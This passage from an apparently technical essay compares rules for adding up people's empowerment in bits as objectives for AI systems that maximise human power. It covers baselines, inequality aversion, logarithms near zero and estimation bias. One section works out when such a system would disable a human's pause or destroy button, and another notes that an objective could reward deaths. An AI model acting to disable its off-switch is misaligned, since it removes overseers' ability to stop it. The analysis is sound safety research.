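| 2.5 bits | 0.5 × 6.5 = 3.25 | 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 | (3, 4) |
| 3 bits | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 | (1, 9) |

A half-bit difference in what Ben would have had without the AI system reverses the ranking, and nobody can observe that quantity once the system is in use. It is also troubling that the more Ben would have without the system, the more the rule favours him. This is reasonable in a negotiation, because someone who loses little by walking away can demand more. But using the rule to share out the benefits of AI carries existing advantages over into the new arrangement.

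A designer also has to decide what "without the AI system" means. Yang and colleagues use an assistant that acts at random as their baseline. When the assistant can freeze people, a random one will sometimes do so, which probably leaves the bystander with less empowerment than an idle assistant would. More of the trained assistants might have counted as disempowering if the baseline had been an idle assistant.

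Another possible baseline is the initial level of power. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule that long-term aggregate power must not fall below its initial value, but they warn that this may be impossible to satisfy. If a flood is about to destroy half a town, everyone may end up below their initial level whatever the AI system does, even if its help leaves them much better off than they would have been without it.

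A baseline without the system can also drift over time. If people lose skills because the system does their work, they would have less empowerment without it, so the same arrangement counts as a larger gain each year. Heitzig and Potham discuss discouraging such dependence by making the system assume that it might break down at any step.

Losses are also a problem. If Ben ends up below his baseline, his gain is negative and has no logarithm. We can still multiply the gains, but the result may be absurd. If Ana and Ben each lose 2 bits, the product is 4, but if they each gain 1 bit, it is only 1. Nash could leave losses aside because nobody in a negotiation has to accept a deal that is worse than no deal. The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' experiments could not refuse an outcome, and many of them ended up below the baseline. Nash's rule cannot rank those outcomes by how bad they are.

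## What does a concave function do to a quantity that is already a logarithm?

Designers who worry about inequality often apply a concave function to each person's figure before adding the results. Such a function flattens as the figure rises, so an extra unit counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot. The logarithm is the usual example, but empowerment in bits is already the logarithm of the effective number of options, N, so it is concave in options before the designer applies any function.

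### The sum of bits as a product of option counts

Logarithms turn products into sums. Therefore

E₁ + E₂ + … = log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ + … = log₂(N₁ × N₂ × …).

The sum of bits ranks situations exactly as the product of everyone's option counts does, so it acts as a Nash product of options. Taking the log of each person's bits before adding them gives the ranking of a Nash product of bits instead. In the situation (1, 9), Ana and Ben have 2 and 512 options, and the product is 1,024, or 2 to the power 10. In (3, 4), they have 8 and 16, and the product is 128, or 2 to the power 7.

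Adding people's bits is equivalent to multiplying their numbers of options, so an extra option raises the total more when it goes to someone who has few. In (1, 9), Ana has 2 options and Ben has 512, so one more option raises the product by half if it goes to Ana but by only 0.2% if it goes to Ben. Suppose an AI system can divide 18 options between them. Giving Ana 2 and Ben 16 yields a product of 32, or 5 bits, while giving them 9 each yields 81, or 6.3 bits. A designer who adds up bits is therefore neutral about inequality in bits but averse to inequality in options.

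This aversion to inequality may not extend to the resources that people use to get options. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI system that divides money between two people. They suggest that bits could be proportional to money if people spend it on paying others to make independent choices in their favour. If the system has 10 units of money and each unit buys one two-way choice, giving everything to one person leaves them with 1,024 options and the other with 1, while an equal split gives each person 32. Every division totals 10 bits, so a designer who wants the equal split has to apply a further concave function to each person's bits before adding them.

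### A second logarithm

Empowerment in bits is already a logarithm, so summing the logs of people's empowerment takes a logarithm of a logarithm and adds more concavity. If person A's empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2 and person B's rises from 10 bits to 11, each gains one bit, but A's gain raises the sum of base-2 logs by 1 and B's raises it by about 0.14.

| What the rule adds up | A's gain | B's gain | A's gain divided by B's |
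|---|---|---|---|
| Options | +2 | +1,024 | 0.002 |
| Bits | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Log₂ of bits | +1 | +0.14 | 7.3 |
| Exponential rule, ξ = 1 | +0.25 | +0.0005 | 512 |

Each rule has its own units, so only the last column can be compared across rules. Adding up options makes B's gain count 512 times as much as A's. The exponential rule with ξ = 1 reverses this ratio, because −2^(−E) equals −1/N and the rule therefore adds up the negative reciprocals of the option counts. The second logarithm also favours A, but much more mildly.

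### Measuring the aversion to inequality

Economists describe the strength of such a preference by its relative inequality aversion, R. If a person with N options contributes g(N) to the total, then

R = −N g″(N) / g′(N).

Here g′ is the value of one more option, and g″ is the rate at which that value changes. When someone's options increase by 1%, the amount that one more option adds to the total falls by about R%. If R is always 2, doubling someone's options divides the value of one more option by four. If the total is simply the sum of everyone's options, R is 0.

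The other rules work out as follows. The base of the logarithm makes no difference to R, so natural logarithms will do.

- For the sum of bits, g = ln N. Then g′ = 1/N and g″ = −1/N², so R = 1.
- For the sum of logs, g = ln(ln N). Then g′ = 1/(N ln N) and g″ = −(1 + ln N)/(N ln N)², so R = 1 + 1/ln N.
- For the exponential rule, g = −N^(−ξ). Then g′ = ξN^(−ξ−1) and g″ = −ξ(ξ + 1)N^(−ξ−2), so R = 1 + ξ.

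In all three cases, the 1 comes from the logarithm that is already in the bits. In general, if a designer applies a function f to each person's bits,

R = 1 − f″(E) / (f′(E) ln 2).

A concave f raises R above 1, and a convex f lowers it below 1. For example, the convex function 2^E undoes the logarithm, so R is 0.

Since ln N is about 0.69E, the R of the sum of logs can also be written as 1 + 1.44/E.

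| Bits | Options | R, sum of bits | R, sum of logs | R, exponential rule with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 3.89 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.44 | 2 |
| 1.44 | 2.7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1.48 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 1.14 | 2 |
| 20 | about a million | 1 | 1.07 | 2 |

The sum of logs is more averse to inequality than the exponential rule only for people with less than 1.44/ξ bits. This threshold is 1.44 bits (about 2.7 options) when ξ = 1 and 14.4 bits (about 22,000 options) when ξ = 0.1. For people with many bits, the sum of logs approaches the plain sum of bits.

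The approach is slow if people's levels are far apart. Under the sum of logs, a small gain for someone with 10 bits always counts twice as much as the same gain for someone with 20 bits. Under the exponential rule with ξ = 1, it counts 1,024 times as much.

One can also express R as an exchange rate. Suppose Ben has twice as many options as Ana, and an AI system takes a few of hers away. For small changes, Ben must gain two options to offset each one Ana loses under the sum of bits, and four under the exponential rule with ξ = 1. Under the sum of logs, he must gain 2.5 if Ana has 16 options and 2.2 if she has 1,024. Heitzig and Potham (2025) give a whole-number version for ξ = 1. If someone with a large number of options, k, loses one, a person with 2k options must gain at least five to make up for it, or another person with k must gain at least two.

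Even a rule that is averse to inequality in bits can favour an unequal division of resources. Heitzig and Potham show this for a case in which a person's bits increase with the square of their resources. If one of two people gets a whole unit, they have 1 bit and 0 bits, and the exponential rule with ξ = 1 gives −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. If each gets half a unit, each has a quarter of a bit, and the rule gives −1.68. The system would give the whole unit to one person, because dividing it equally halves the total number of bits.

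### From delays to the exponential rule

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose the exponential rule partly because its shape is familiar. Welfare economists commonly use functions with constant relative aversion or constant absolute aversion, −f″/f′. Because bits are the logarithm of options, constant absolute aversion in bits is the same as constant relative aversion in options. A year later, Heitzig and Potham derived the rule from axioms that apply to goal-attainment power, I, which can be negative unless the list of goals has coverage.

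The first few axioms amount to anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and independence of the unconcerned, which are conditions from the uniqueness theorems above. A theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu then implies that the ranking must come from adding up f(I) over everyone, for some increasing function f that could still have almost any shape.

An axiom called delay invariance narrows this down. Suppose everyone has to wait longer for every goal, which multiplies each C_g, the discounted chance of reaching goal g, by the same factor b. The sum of C_g^ζ then shrinks by the factor b^ζ, and because power is the logarithm of that sum,

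I becomes I + ζ log₂ b.

With b = ½ and ζ = 2, everyone loses 2 bits, whether they had 3 or 30. Heitzig and Potham require that a delay like this never change which of two situations ranks higher. Their 2025 paper had a similar requirement for a different reason. If a designer discovers an overlooked risk that reduces everyone's chances by the same factor, the discovery should not change what the AI system does.

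A delay is therefore a common shift in bits, and the requirement determines the shape of f. The rate at which the rule trades a small gain for Ana against a small loss for Ben is f′(I_Ana)/f′(I_Ben). If common shifts never affect the ranking, this rate must stay the same when both figures move by the same number of bits. So moving along the scale by a given distance must always multiply the slope by the same factor. Only three kinds of function do this, apart from constants that make no difference:

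- 2^(ξI), whose slope rises;
- I itself, whose slope is constant, which gives the sum of bits;
- −2^(−ξI), whose slope falls, which gives the exponential rule.

Heitzig and Potham then select the third with either of two further axioms, the Pigou-Dalton principle or limited trade-off. Limited trade-off requires that some losses to one person be too large to offset with any gain to an equally powerful person. For example, suppose Ana and Ben have 3 bits each, so that the exponential rule with ξ = 1 gives a total of −0.25. If Ana drops to 2 bits, her term alone is −0.25. Ben's term is always negative, so the total stays below −0.25 however powerful he becomes.

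The derivation needs neither of them. Another axiom, disempowerment focus, requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave the group's power unchanged. That person's term must then be zero, so f must approach zero as power grows. The other two functions grow without limit, so this axiom excludes them on its own. Anyone who prefers the sum of bits will reject this axiom, because under the sum such a person adds an unlimited amount. The derivation is therefore an argument against the sum only for someone who already thinks the measure should focus on disempowerment.

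Disempowerment focus also has the odd consequence that adding people lowers group power. If a person with unlimited power adds nothing to it, anyone with less must subtract something. With ξ = 1, one person with 3 bits gives a group power of 3, but two people with 3 bits each give a group power of 2. An AI system using the measure to compare futures would count each additional person as a loss. This problem arises as soon as the number of people can change, not only "in very large contexts", where Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics.

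### Why the logarithm of bits does not qualify

The logarithm of bits is concave, so it satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle wherever it is defined, but it fails delay invariance. Its slope is proportional to 1/I. If Ana has 1 bit and Ben has 9, a small gain for her counts 9 times as much as the same gain for him. If each had 4 more bits, her gain would count only 2.6 times as much as his.

A delay can therefore reverse a ranking, as the common shift of 4 bits did earlier. With ζ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, each person loses 4 bits if everyone has to wait 138 steps longer. The sum of logs also violates limited trade-off. If Ana and Ben have 3 bits each and Ana drops to 2, the sum still increases if Ben rises above 4.5 bits.

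Relaxing the independence axiom would not permit the logarithm. d'Aspremont and Gevers, combining results by the economist Udo Ebert, apply independence only between situations in which people keep the same rank from worst off to best off. Given the Pigou-Dalton principle and the other usual conditions, invariance to common shifts still leaves only sums and exponential rules, though worse-off people may now have larger weights. Products appear in a companion theorem, which assumes invariance to common rescalings.

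That theorem is the relevant one for empowerment itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a breakdown that everyone would notice and that would stop all actions from having an effect. The channel from actions to outcomes then carries its usual information half the time and nothing otherwise, so its capacity halves. The drinks machine that delivered 90% of the time gave 0.9 bits for the same reason. If such a breakdown prevents people from reaching any of their goals, their goal-attainment power falls by a fixed amount instead of halving.

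| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Either measure, without the risk | 3 bits | 9 bits |
| Goal-attainment power with the risk, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 7 bits |
| Empowerment with the risk | 1.5 bits | 4.5 bits |

A shared risk of failure shifts Heitzig and Potham's measure but rescales channel capacity. If a designer requires that such a risk not affect rankings of empowerment, the power rules remain, including the sum of bits and the sum of logs, but the exponential rule does not. For example, a 75% chance of breakdown would leave everyone with a quarter of their bits, and that change reversed the exponential rule's ranking of the usual pair earlier. Heitzig and Potham's argument therefore supports the exponential rule for their measure but not for channel capacity.

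Read literally, the delay invariance axiom never applies under the coverage requirement, even for goal-attainment power. Coverage means that at least one goal always has a C_g of exactly 1, so no state can have all its values discounted. The weaker requirement in the 2025 paper avoids this problem.

If coverage stays the same and only the unmet goals are delayed, people lose different amounts. In this example, b = ½ and ζ = 2 again, and each person has one goal already met and the rest within immediate reach. A person with 1,024 goals loses almost the full 2 bits, dropping from 10 bits to 8.00. Someone with two goals drops from 1 bit to 0.32, and someone with one goal stays at 0. The argument for the exponential shape is therefore weakest for people with little power, whom the rule is supposed to protect.

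### The pause button, recalculated

The difference between bits and option counts also affects one of Heitzig and Potham's results about safety. They ask whether a system that maximises human power would let a person pause it. The person has y bits of power with the system's help while it is active, but only x bits while it is paused. An enabled pause button adds 1 bit in both cases, because the person can then choose whether to pause. The system expects the person to have it paused with probability p at each step where that is possible, and it discounts the future by a factor γ per step. It weighs the extra bit against the occasional loss of d = y − x bits.

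To combine power at different times, Heitzig and Potham again use an exponential function, with a parameter η for aversion to unequal power over time. In their general formula for a single person, a moment with I bits contributes −2^(−ξηI). In the proof about the pause button, however, they use −I^(−ξη), which raises the number of bits to a power. That exponent would be correct for X, the effective number of attainable goals, since 2^(−ξηI) = X^(−ξη). They measured power by X in the 2025 version of the example. In the later version they switched to bits but kept the old function, which probably explains the error.

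Take ξη = 1. If the system disables the button, every step contributes −2^(−y). If it enables the button, the long-run average puts a weight of 1 − γp on active steps and γp on paused ones. Enabling is better when

(1 − γp) 2^(−(y+1)) + γp 2^(−(x+1)) < 2^(−y).

Multiplying both sides by 2^(y+1) gives 1 − γp + γp 2^d < 2, and therefore

γp < 1/(2^d − 1).

With the function in the published proof, the condition is instead (1 − γp)/(y + 1) + γp/(x + 1) < 1/y, which simplifies to

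γp < (x + 1)/(yd).

For large x and y, this is about 1/d.

| Bits lost when the system is paused | Limit on γp, published function | Limit on γp, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| 2 | about 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | about 1/5 | 1/31 |
| 10 | about 1/10 | 1/1,023 |

Heitzig and Potham calculated that, for y = 100 and x = 90, the system enables the pause button if p is below roughly 1/11, and the published formula gives the same figure. With the corrected formula, the system would disable the button if it expected the person to have it paused more than about once in a thousand steps.

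The gap is so large because a loss of 10 bits divides the number of attainable goals by 1,024. The correct function gives a paused step 1,024 times the weight of an active one, while the published function gives it only 1.11 times. At 100 bits, the published function has a relative aversion R of 1.03, compared with 2 for the exponential function.

Delay invariance provides an independent check. If x and y both fall by 90 bits, to 0 and 10, the published limit drops from 1/11 to 1/100, although shifting both by the same amount should not change it. The corrected limit depends only on d.

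The system still enables the pause button unless pausing is too likely or the system's help is too valuable, as Heitzig and Potham concluded. But both limits are much lower, and each further bit of help roughly halves the tolerable probability of pausing. The correction also affects a second button, which permanently destroys the system. With the same 10-bit loss, a discount factor of 0.99 and a negligible chance of pausing, the system would enable that button only if the chance of its use were below about 1 in 400,000 per step, compared with roughly 1 in 1,000 under the published function.

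### Logarithms of data rates

Engineers who run wireless networks have long had to choose whether to apply one logarithm or two. They divide a limited radio spectrum among many users, and they often aim for proportional fairness. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), which applies the idea to artificial agents with partly conflicting interests, defines it formally. An allocation is proportionally fair if, when switching to any other feasible allocation, everyone's percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. Such an allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of what people get.

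*Radio Resource Management for the Uplink of Hybrid Beamforming Systems* (2026) describes proportional fairness as standard practice and scores it by the geometric mean of users' data rates, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum of the rates' logarithms. In each time slot, the network divides each user's possible rate by that user's recent average and maximises the sum of these ratios. Each bit delivered to a user who has averaged 1 megabit per second therefore counts ten times as much as a bit delivered to one who has averaged 10.

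The percentage definition can fail when there are only a few alternatives. If we move from (1, 9) to (3, 4), Ana gains 200% and Ben loses 56%. If we move back, Ana loses 67% and Ben gains 125%. The percentage changes add up to a positive total in both directions, so neither situation is proportionally fair, although the sum of logs ranks (3, 4) higher. A network could alternate between the two, which gives averages of 2 and 6.5. Their product is 13, higher than for either situation alone. Averaging makes sense for data rates because the data accumulate, but having 1 bit of influence today and 3 tomorrow may not be equivalent to having 2 on both days.

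A data rate is already a logarithm, since up to a constant it equals log₂(1 + SINR), where SINR is the signal-to-noise ratio with interference counted as noise. An engineer who takes the logarithm of the SINR therefore applies one logarithm, while one who takes the logarithm of the rate applies two. *Enhanced Fairness and Scalability of Power Control Schemes in Multi-Cell Massive MIMO* (Ghazanfari, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) compares schemes of both kinds for networks whose base stations have many antennas. An established scheme maximises the product of all users' SINRs. When signals are strong, the logarithm of this product is close to the sum of the rates, so the scheme roughly maximises the sum of bits. The paper's own scheme gives every user in a cell the same guaranteed SINR and then maximises the product of the cells' guaranteed rates, which amounts to maximising a sum of log bits.

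The two products can rank allocations differently. Suppose a network can give two users SINRs of 63 and 1, or 7 each. The rates are then 6 and 1, or 3 each. The unequal allocation has the higher product of SINRs (63 against 49), but the equal one has the higher product of rates (9 against 6).

Ghazanfari and colleagues argue for using rates because this helps users with weak signals and because rates are "the operationally meaningful physical quantities". The second reason is more useful for empowerment. Phone users notice how fast their data arrive, so it is natural to begin with the rate, even though it is a logarithm of something else. Summing the logarithms of people's empowerment in bits is ordinary proportional fairness if bits are what matters to them. If options are what matters, the sum of bits is already proportionally fair, and the second logarithm needs a separate justification.

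The logarithm's behaviour at zero also causes problems in wireless engineering. *Rethinking Fractional Programming for Joint Uplink Scheduling and Power Control* (2026) raises any average rate below 10^(−12) to that value when scoring one of the methods it compares, because a single user with a rate of zero would otherwise make the network's total minus infinity.

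## What happens to a sum of logs as someone's empowerment approaches zero?

A sum of logs adds up log₂ E across people, where E is a person's empowerment in bits and can be tiny or exactly zero. As E approaches zero, log₂ E falls without limit, and the value of an additional bit grows in proportion to 1/E. A sum of bits avoids this problem because a person with zero bits adds nothing to the total.

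| Ana's empowerment | How often a lamp switch worth this much works | log₂ E | Weight of a small gain, compared with someone at 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Always | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 bits | 68% of the time | −3.3 | 100 |
| 0.01 bits | 56% | −6.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 bits | 52% | −10.0 | 10,000 |
| 0 bits | 50% | −∞ | Unlimited |

Raising Ana from 0.01 to 0.02 bits therefore counts as much as raising Ben from 10 to 20. Her switch would work 58% of the time instead of 56%, while he would go from about a thousand options to about a million. Someone might accept that exchange because Ana has so little, but the same rule gives as much weight to a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002 bits, which nobody flipping a switch would notice.

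### When every choice scores the same

Suppose a third person, Cara, has zero bits whatever the AI system does, because she is under a general anaesthetic for the whole horizon. Someone whose empowerment is the same under every choice normally doesn't affect the ranking, but Cara's zero makes every total minus infinity. The sum then gives the system no reason to prefer 3 bits for Ana and 4 for Ben to a hundredth of a bit each.

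Researchers who study the fair division of goods often face this problem because they also use the Nash product. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (2020) includes an example in which two people want only the same item. One of them has to go without, so the product is zero for every division, however well or badly it treats everyone else. *Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation* (2020) studies agents of two types who take places in a network and want neighbours of their own type. In a star network, where one central place is joined to all the others, every agent whose type differs from that of the agent in the centre gets nothing.

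Even a small chance of a zero causes the problem. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving Ana with zero bits, its expected score includes one millionth of minus infinity, which is still minus infinity. Every realistic policy has some such risk for somebody, so they all tie again.

The expected score depends on details that ought not to matter. Ordinary computer arithmetic stores positive numbers down to about 2^(−1074). A one-in-a-million chance of falling from 1 bit to that value would lower the expected score by only about 0.001, while the same chance of falling to exactly zero lowers it by an infinite amount. The score also depends on where the model places a possible breakdown. A one-in-a-million chance of a breakdown inside the channel, between Ana's action and its result, reduces her capacity by a millionth and hardly affects the logarithm. Placing the same breakdown just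 before she acts creates a separate scenario with zero bits, which makes the expected score minus infinity.

A designer could average each person's bits over the possible scenarios before taking the logarithm. A small risk of someone ending up with zero bits would then have only a small effect on the score. But suppose a coin toss gives either Ana or Ben 10 bits and the other none. Each averages 5 bits, so the toss gets the same score as giving both of them 5 bits for certain, even though it always leaves one of them with none.

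Over a long enough horizon everyone dies, so a score that adds up log E at every future moment is minus infinity for every policy. The designer could remove people from the sum when they die, but someone with half a bit contributes log₂ 0.5 = −1, so their death would raise the total by 1. An AI system maximising this total would gain from the death of anyone with less than 1 bit, or less than 3.32 bits if the designer measured empowerment in decimal digits.

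### Reading a true zero from samples

A program usually has to estimate empowerment by trying each action many times and counting the results. Suppose Ana has four actions that make no difference to which of ten outcomes occurs. By chance, the counts will still differ slightly between actions, so the mutual information calculated from them will be positive even though her true empowerment is zero. The estimate can never be negative, so these errors do not average out.

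Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the size of this error. With r actions, s outcomes and n samples, the estimate is too high on average by about

(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n

in natural units, which one divides by 0.69 to get bits. For Ana, with 1,000 samples, this is 27/2,000 = 0.0135, or about 0.02 bits.

| Samples | Average estimate of a true zero | Its log₂ |
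|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0195 bits | −5.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00195 bits | −9.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.000195 bits | −12.3 |

Estimation error barely changes the sum of bits. Under the sum of logs, however, ten times as many samples lower Ana's score by 3.3, which is as much as Ben would lose by falling from 10 bits to 1. If an assistant scattered Ana at random over ten places instead of two, the error would become nine times as large and her score would rise by about 3.2. Her real empowerment is the same in every case. An assistant trained on such estimates could learn to randomize what happens to powerless people instead of giving them influence.

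Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment in their grid experiments from raw counts like these, without a correction. Because they added up bits, an error of a few hundredths would have made little difference. If they had summed logs, they would also have had the opposite problem, because a bystander who is frozen for all three steps of the horizon ends up on the same square after every move. The estimate is then exactly zero, and its logarithm is undefined.

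Subtracting the expected error helps with estimates in bits. In Bâ's car insurance example, drivers' ages carry about 0.014 bits of information about the severity of their claims. With 100 drivers, the uncorrected estimate is too high by three times that amount, but the corrected estimates centre near the true value. When the true value is zero, however, many corrected estimates are negative and so have no logarithm. For Ana's four actions and ten outcomes, this would happen in about 54% of runs.

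Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha, in *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage*, replace negative estimates with zero. They were measuring how much a computer system reveals about its users, so any value near zero was a good result. They tested a program that forwards emails in a different order to hide who is writing to whom. After 1,000 trials, the estimated capacity between the order of arrival and the order of departure was 0.023. At least 95% of tests on a program with no leak would have given less than 0.0355, so they found no evidence of a leak.

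For their purpose, it hardly mattered whether the true value was 0.023 or zero, but in a sum of logs the first contributes −5.4 and the second minus infinity. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues note that a single test cannot distinguish zero from a very small amount. They instead run 40 separate analyses and see how much the results vary, because the variance shrinks faster with sample size when the true value is zero. Even this may need repeating with larger samples. They also warn that statistical estimates are ill suited to any measure that treats a tiny chance of total loss as much worse than none. The expected sum of logs is such a measure.

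### Adding a floor

The simplest repair is to add a small constant ε to everyone's bits before taking the logarithm. A person with zero bits then contributes log₂ ε, which is finite. However, the choice of ε now determines how much a person's first bit is worth. Moving someone from 0 to 1 bit adds

log₂((1 + ε)/ε).

With ε = 0.01, this is 6.7, so Ana's first bit counts as much as 6.7 doublings for someone who already has many bits. With ε equal to one millionth, it counts as much as 20 doublings. The engineers who used a floor of 10^(−12) for data rates could treat the floor as a technical detail because their goal was to score a method on a network. But in a rule for sharing out influence, choosing the floor means deciding how bad it is to have no influence.

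A designer could try to avoid that decision by choosing ε according to the accuracy of the estimates. With ε = 0.1, mistaking a true zero for 0.02 bits changes the score by only 0.26. But the value of Ana's first bit, which is 3.5 doublings at this ε, would then depend on how many simulations the designer could run. A designer with a faster computer could choose a smaller ε, which would protect Ana more.

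Any floor also removes the main attraction of the sum of logs, which was that an error in Ana's unit could not change the ranking. With a floor, such an error can change it, because ε is the same number of bits for everyone.

Setting ε to 1 gives log₂(1 + E), which is 0 at zero bits and 1 at one bit. Ana's first bit therefore counts as much as Ben's rise from 1 bit to 3, or from 3 to 7. This floor is less arbitrary than most because one bit is a natural unit of influence, but it is also much less protective. It scores (0, 9) and (1, 4) equally, since 1 × 10 = 2 × 5. An AI system could therefore take away Ana's only bit if this raised Ben from 4 bits to slightly more than 9.

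### Counting the people above zero first

The Nash product became popular in fair division partly because Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues proved, in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, that maximising it is fair even when the goods cannot be split, in the sense that nobody envies another person's share by more than a single item. To deal with zeros, *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* uses a two-stage rule that first makes the number of people above zero as large as possible, then maximises the product of those people's values. Under this rule, Cara's anaesthetic no longer prevents the system from helping Ana and Ben.

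*Fairness under Equal-Sized Bundles* (2025) uses the rule in a proof about swapping one item between two people. If either person has nothing of value and the swap would leave both with something, the original division cannot have been the best, because the swap increases the number of people above zero. If both have something and a third person has nothing, the proof compares the two divisions by the product of values among the people above zero.

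The first stage makes sense for goods that cannot be split, because the smallest step above zero is a whole item, but empowerment has no smallest step. An AI system could lift a prisoner above zero by installing a lamp switch that works 50.01% of the time, which gives 0.00000003 bits. The rule would rank that ahead of any gain to people who already have influence. The number of people counted as above zero would also depend on the estimation method, since uncorrected estimates will usually put everyone above zero, while corrected ones will put many powerless people at zero by chance.

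*Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* proved that no continuous ranking can satisfy strong Pareto and ignore separate rescalings once zeros are possible. The two-stage rule gives up continuity, but its rankings can still change when one person's figures are rescaled. It ranks (0, 9) above (4, 0), because one person is above zero in each and 9 is more than 4. Tripling Ana's figures turns the second situation into (12, 0), which then ranks higher. The designer therefore still needs to know how Ana's bits compare with Ben's when different people are at zero.

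### Milder powers and leximin

Another option is to replace the logarithm with a power. *Budget-feasible Maximum Nash Social Welfare Allocation is Almost Envy-free* (2020) describes a family of averages that includes both. Each member raises everyone's value to a power p, averages the results and then raises that average to the power 1/p. The result is the ordinary average when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean, which ranks situations in the same order as the Nash product, as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest value.

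Adding up each person's bits raised to a power p between 0 and 1 gives a finite sum even when someone has zero bits. With p = ½, the rule adds up square roots, so Ana's first bit counts as much as Ben's rise from 1 bit to 4. With p = 0.1, it counts as much as a rise from 1 bit to 1,024. In general, the first bit counts as much as 1/p doublings from 1 bit, so a designer can make it as valuable as they like, though never infinitely so, by lowering p. Multiplying everyone's bits by the same factor also leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas it can change the ranking under a rule with a fixed floor.

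Under a square root, the weight of a tiny gain still grows without limit as empowerment E approaches zero, but much more slowly than under the logarithm. A small gain at 0.01 bits counts about 32 times as much as one at 10 bits, compared with 1,000 times under the logarithm. Estimation errors therefore matter less. Estimating a true zero as 0.002 bits instead of 0.02 changes the score by about 0.1, as much as a rise from 1 bit to 1.2. The drawback is that one person's large gain can again outweigh another's loss of their last bit. For example, the square root ranks (0, 9) level with (1, 4), since 0 + 3 = 1 + 2.

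Leximin needs no numerical score, so nothing diverges. If Cara has zero bits in every situation, leximin ranks the situations by the next worst off person. This works only if her figures are exactly equal. If one simulation gives her 0.019 bits and another gives her 0.021, leximin chooses the second situation whatever happens to Ana and Ben, so sampling noise decides the outcome. Rounding small figures to zero would prevent this, but the designer would have to choose a threshold, which raises the same questions as choosing a floor. Leximin also doesn't determine how to handle risk until someone specifies whether to apply it to people's expected bits or to something else.

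### Protecting the last bit

Under the exponential rule, a person with zero empowerment contributes a finite amount, −2⁰ = −1. Gains to other people also have a limited total value, as the limited trade-off axiom requires. Heitzig and Potham use this to calculate how far the rule protects someone's last bit of empowerment.

Suppose Ana and k other people have 1 bit each, which gives a total of −(k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). If Ana drops to zero, her term alone is −1. The other terms remain negative however much those people gain, so the new total is below −1. The loss is therefore impossible to offset if the old total was at least −1, which means

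k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, k is 1, so no gain to one other person can make up for Ana's loss, but large enough gains to two others can. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 because it gives this protection against a single person. With ξ = 10, no gains to 1,023 other people can make up for her loss. Extending that protection to eight billion people requires ξ to be about 33.

The figure depends on how much empowerment the others start with. If they each have b bits instead of 1, a similar calculation shows that the gains of up to 2^(ξb) − 2^(ξ(b−1)) people cannot outweigh the loss of Ana's last bit. People who start with more have less left to gain on this scale, so if everyone else has 10 bits, a ξ of about 3.3 is enough to protect Ana against eight billion people. If they start with half a bit, even ξ = 33 protects her against only about 93,000. That may be acceptable, because the people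 gaining started with less than she did.

A value as high as 33 affects much more than last bits, because it gives someone with 2 bits less than one eight-billionth of the weight of someone with 1. If Ana, at 1 bit, lost a hundredth of a bit, about 2.2 billion people would have to rise from 2 bits to unlimited power to offset her loss. The rule is then very close to leximin. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to "minimal individual rights", an idea from welfare economics. But a right to some minimum would not by itself explain why a person well above that minimum should have such priority over someone slightly better off.

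Their result assumes that power cannot fall below zero bits, but goal-attainment power can if the list of goals lacks coverage. A person's effective number of attainable goals, X, can then approach zero. The exponential rule contributes −X^(−ξ), so the divergence returns and is faster than the logarithm's. With ξ = 1, for example, the contribution is −100 when X is 0.01.

### A guarantee or a form of fanaticism?

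Some designers might want the sum of logs to diverge. If the penalty for a person losing all influence is finite, enough modest benefits to others will outweigh it, and an AI system that serves billions of people could find many such benefits or overestimate them. An infinite penalty rules out this trade-off however large the population is, and nobody has to set a parameter correctly for it to work.

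The next table shows how much protection this gives by listing how many people would have to go from 1 bit to 2 to outweigh a loss to Ana, who starts with 1 bit.

| Rule | Ana falls to 0.01 bits | Ana falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of bits | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of log₂(1 + E) | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential rule, ξ = 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of square roots | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of logs with ε = 0.01 | 6 | 7 |
| Sum of logs | 7 | No number is enough |
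| Exponential rule, ξ = 33 | 6.8 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Leximin | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Under the sum of logs, gains to seven people are enough to justify leaving Ana with a switch that works 56% of the time, but no number of people gaining can justify leaving her with one that works 50% of the time. The rule therefore protects her only from the last, imperceptible step to zero. A large enough population can outweigh any smaller loss, because gains have no upper limit under this rule. If eight billion people each gained 1%, the total would rise by about 115 million, which would outweigh Ana's fall to 2^(−100,000,000) bits, a level at which she would have no influence for any practical purpose.

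The infinite penalty is also too strong under risk. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of an extreme outcome override everything else. Suppose one policy gives everyone a thousandth of a bit for certain, and another gives everyone 10 bits except for a one-in-a-trillion chance that one person gets none. The expected sum of logs ranks the first policy higher, because its score is finite and the second's is negative infinity.

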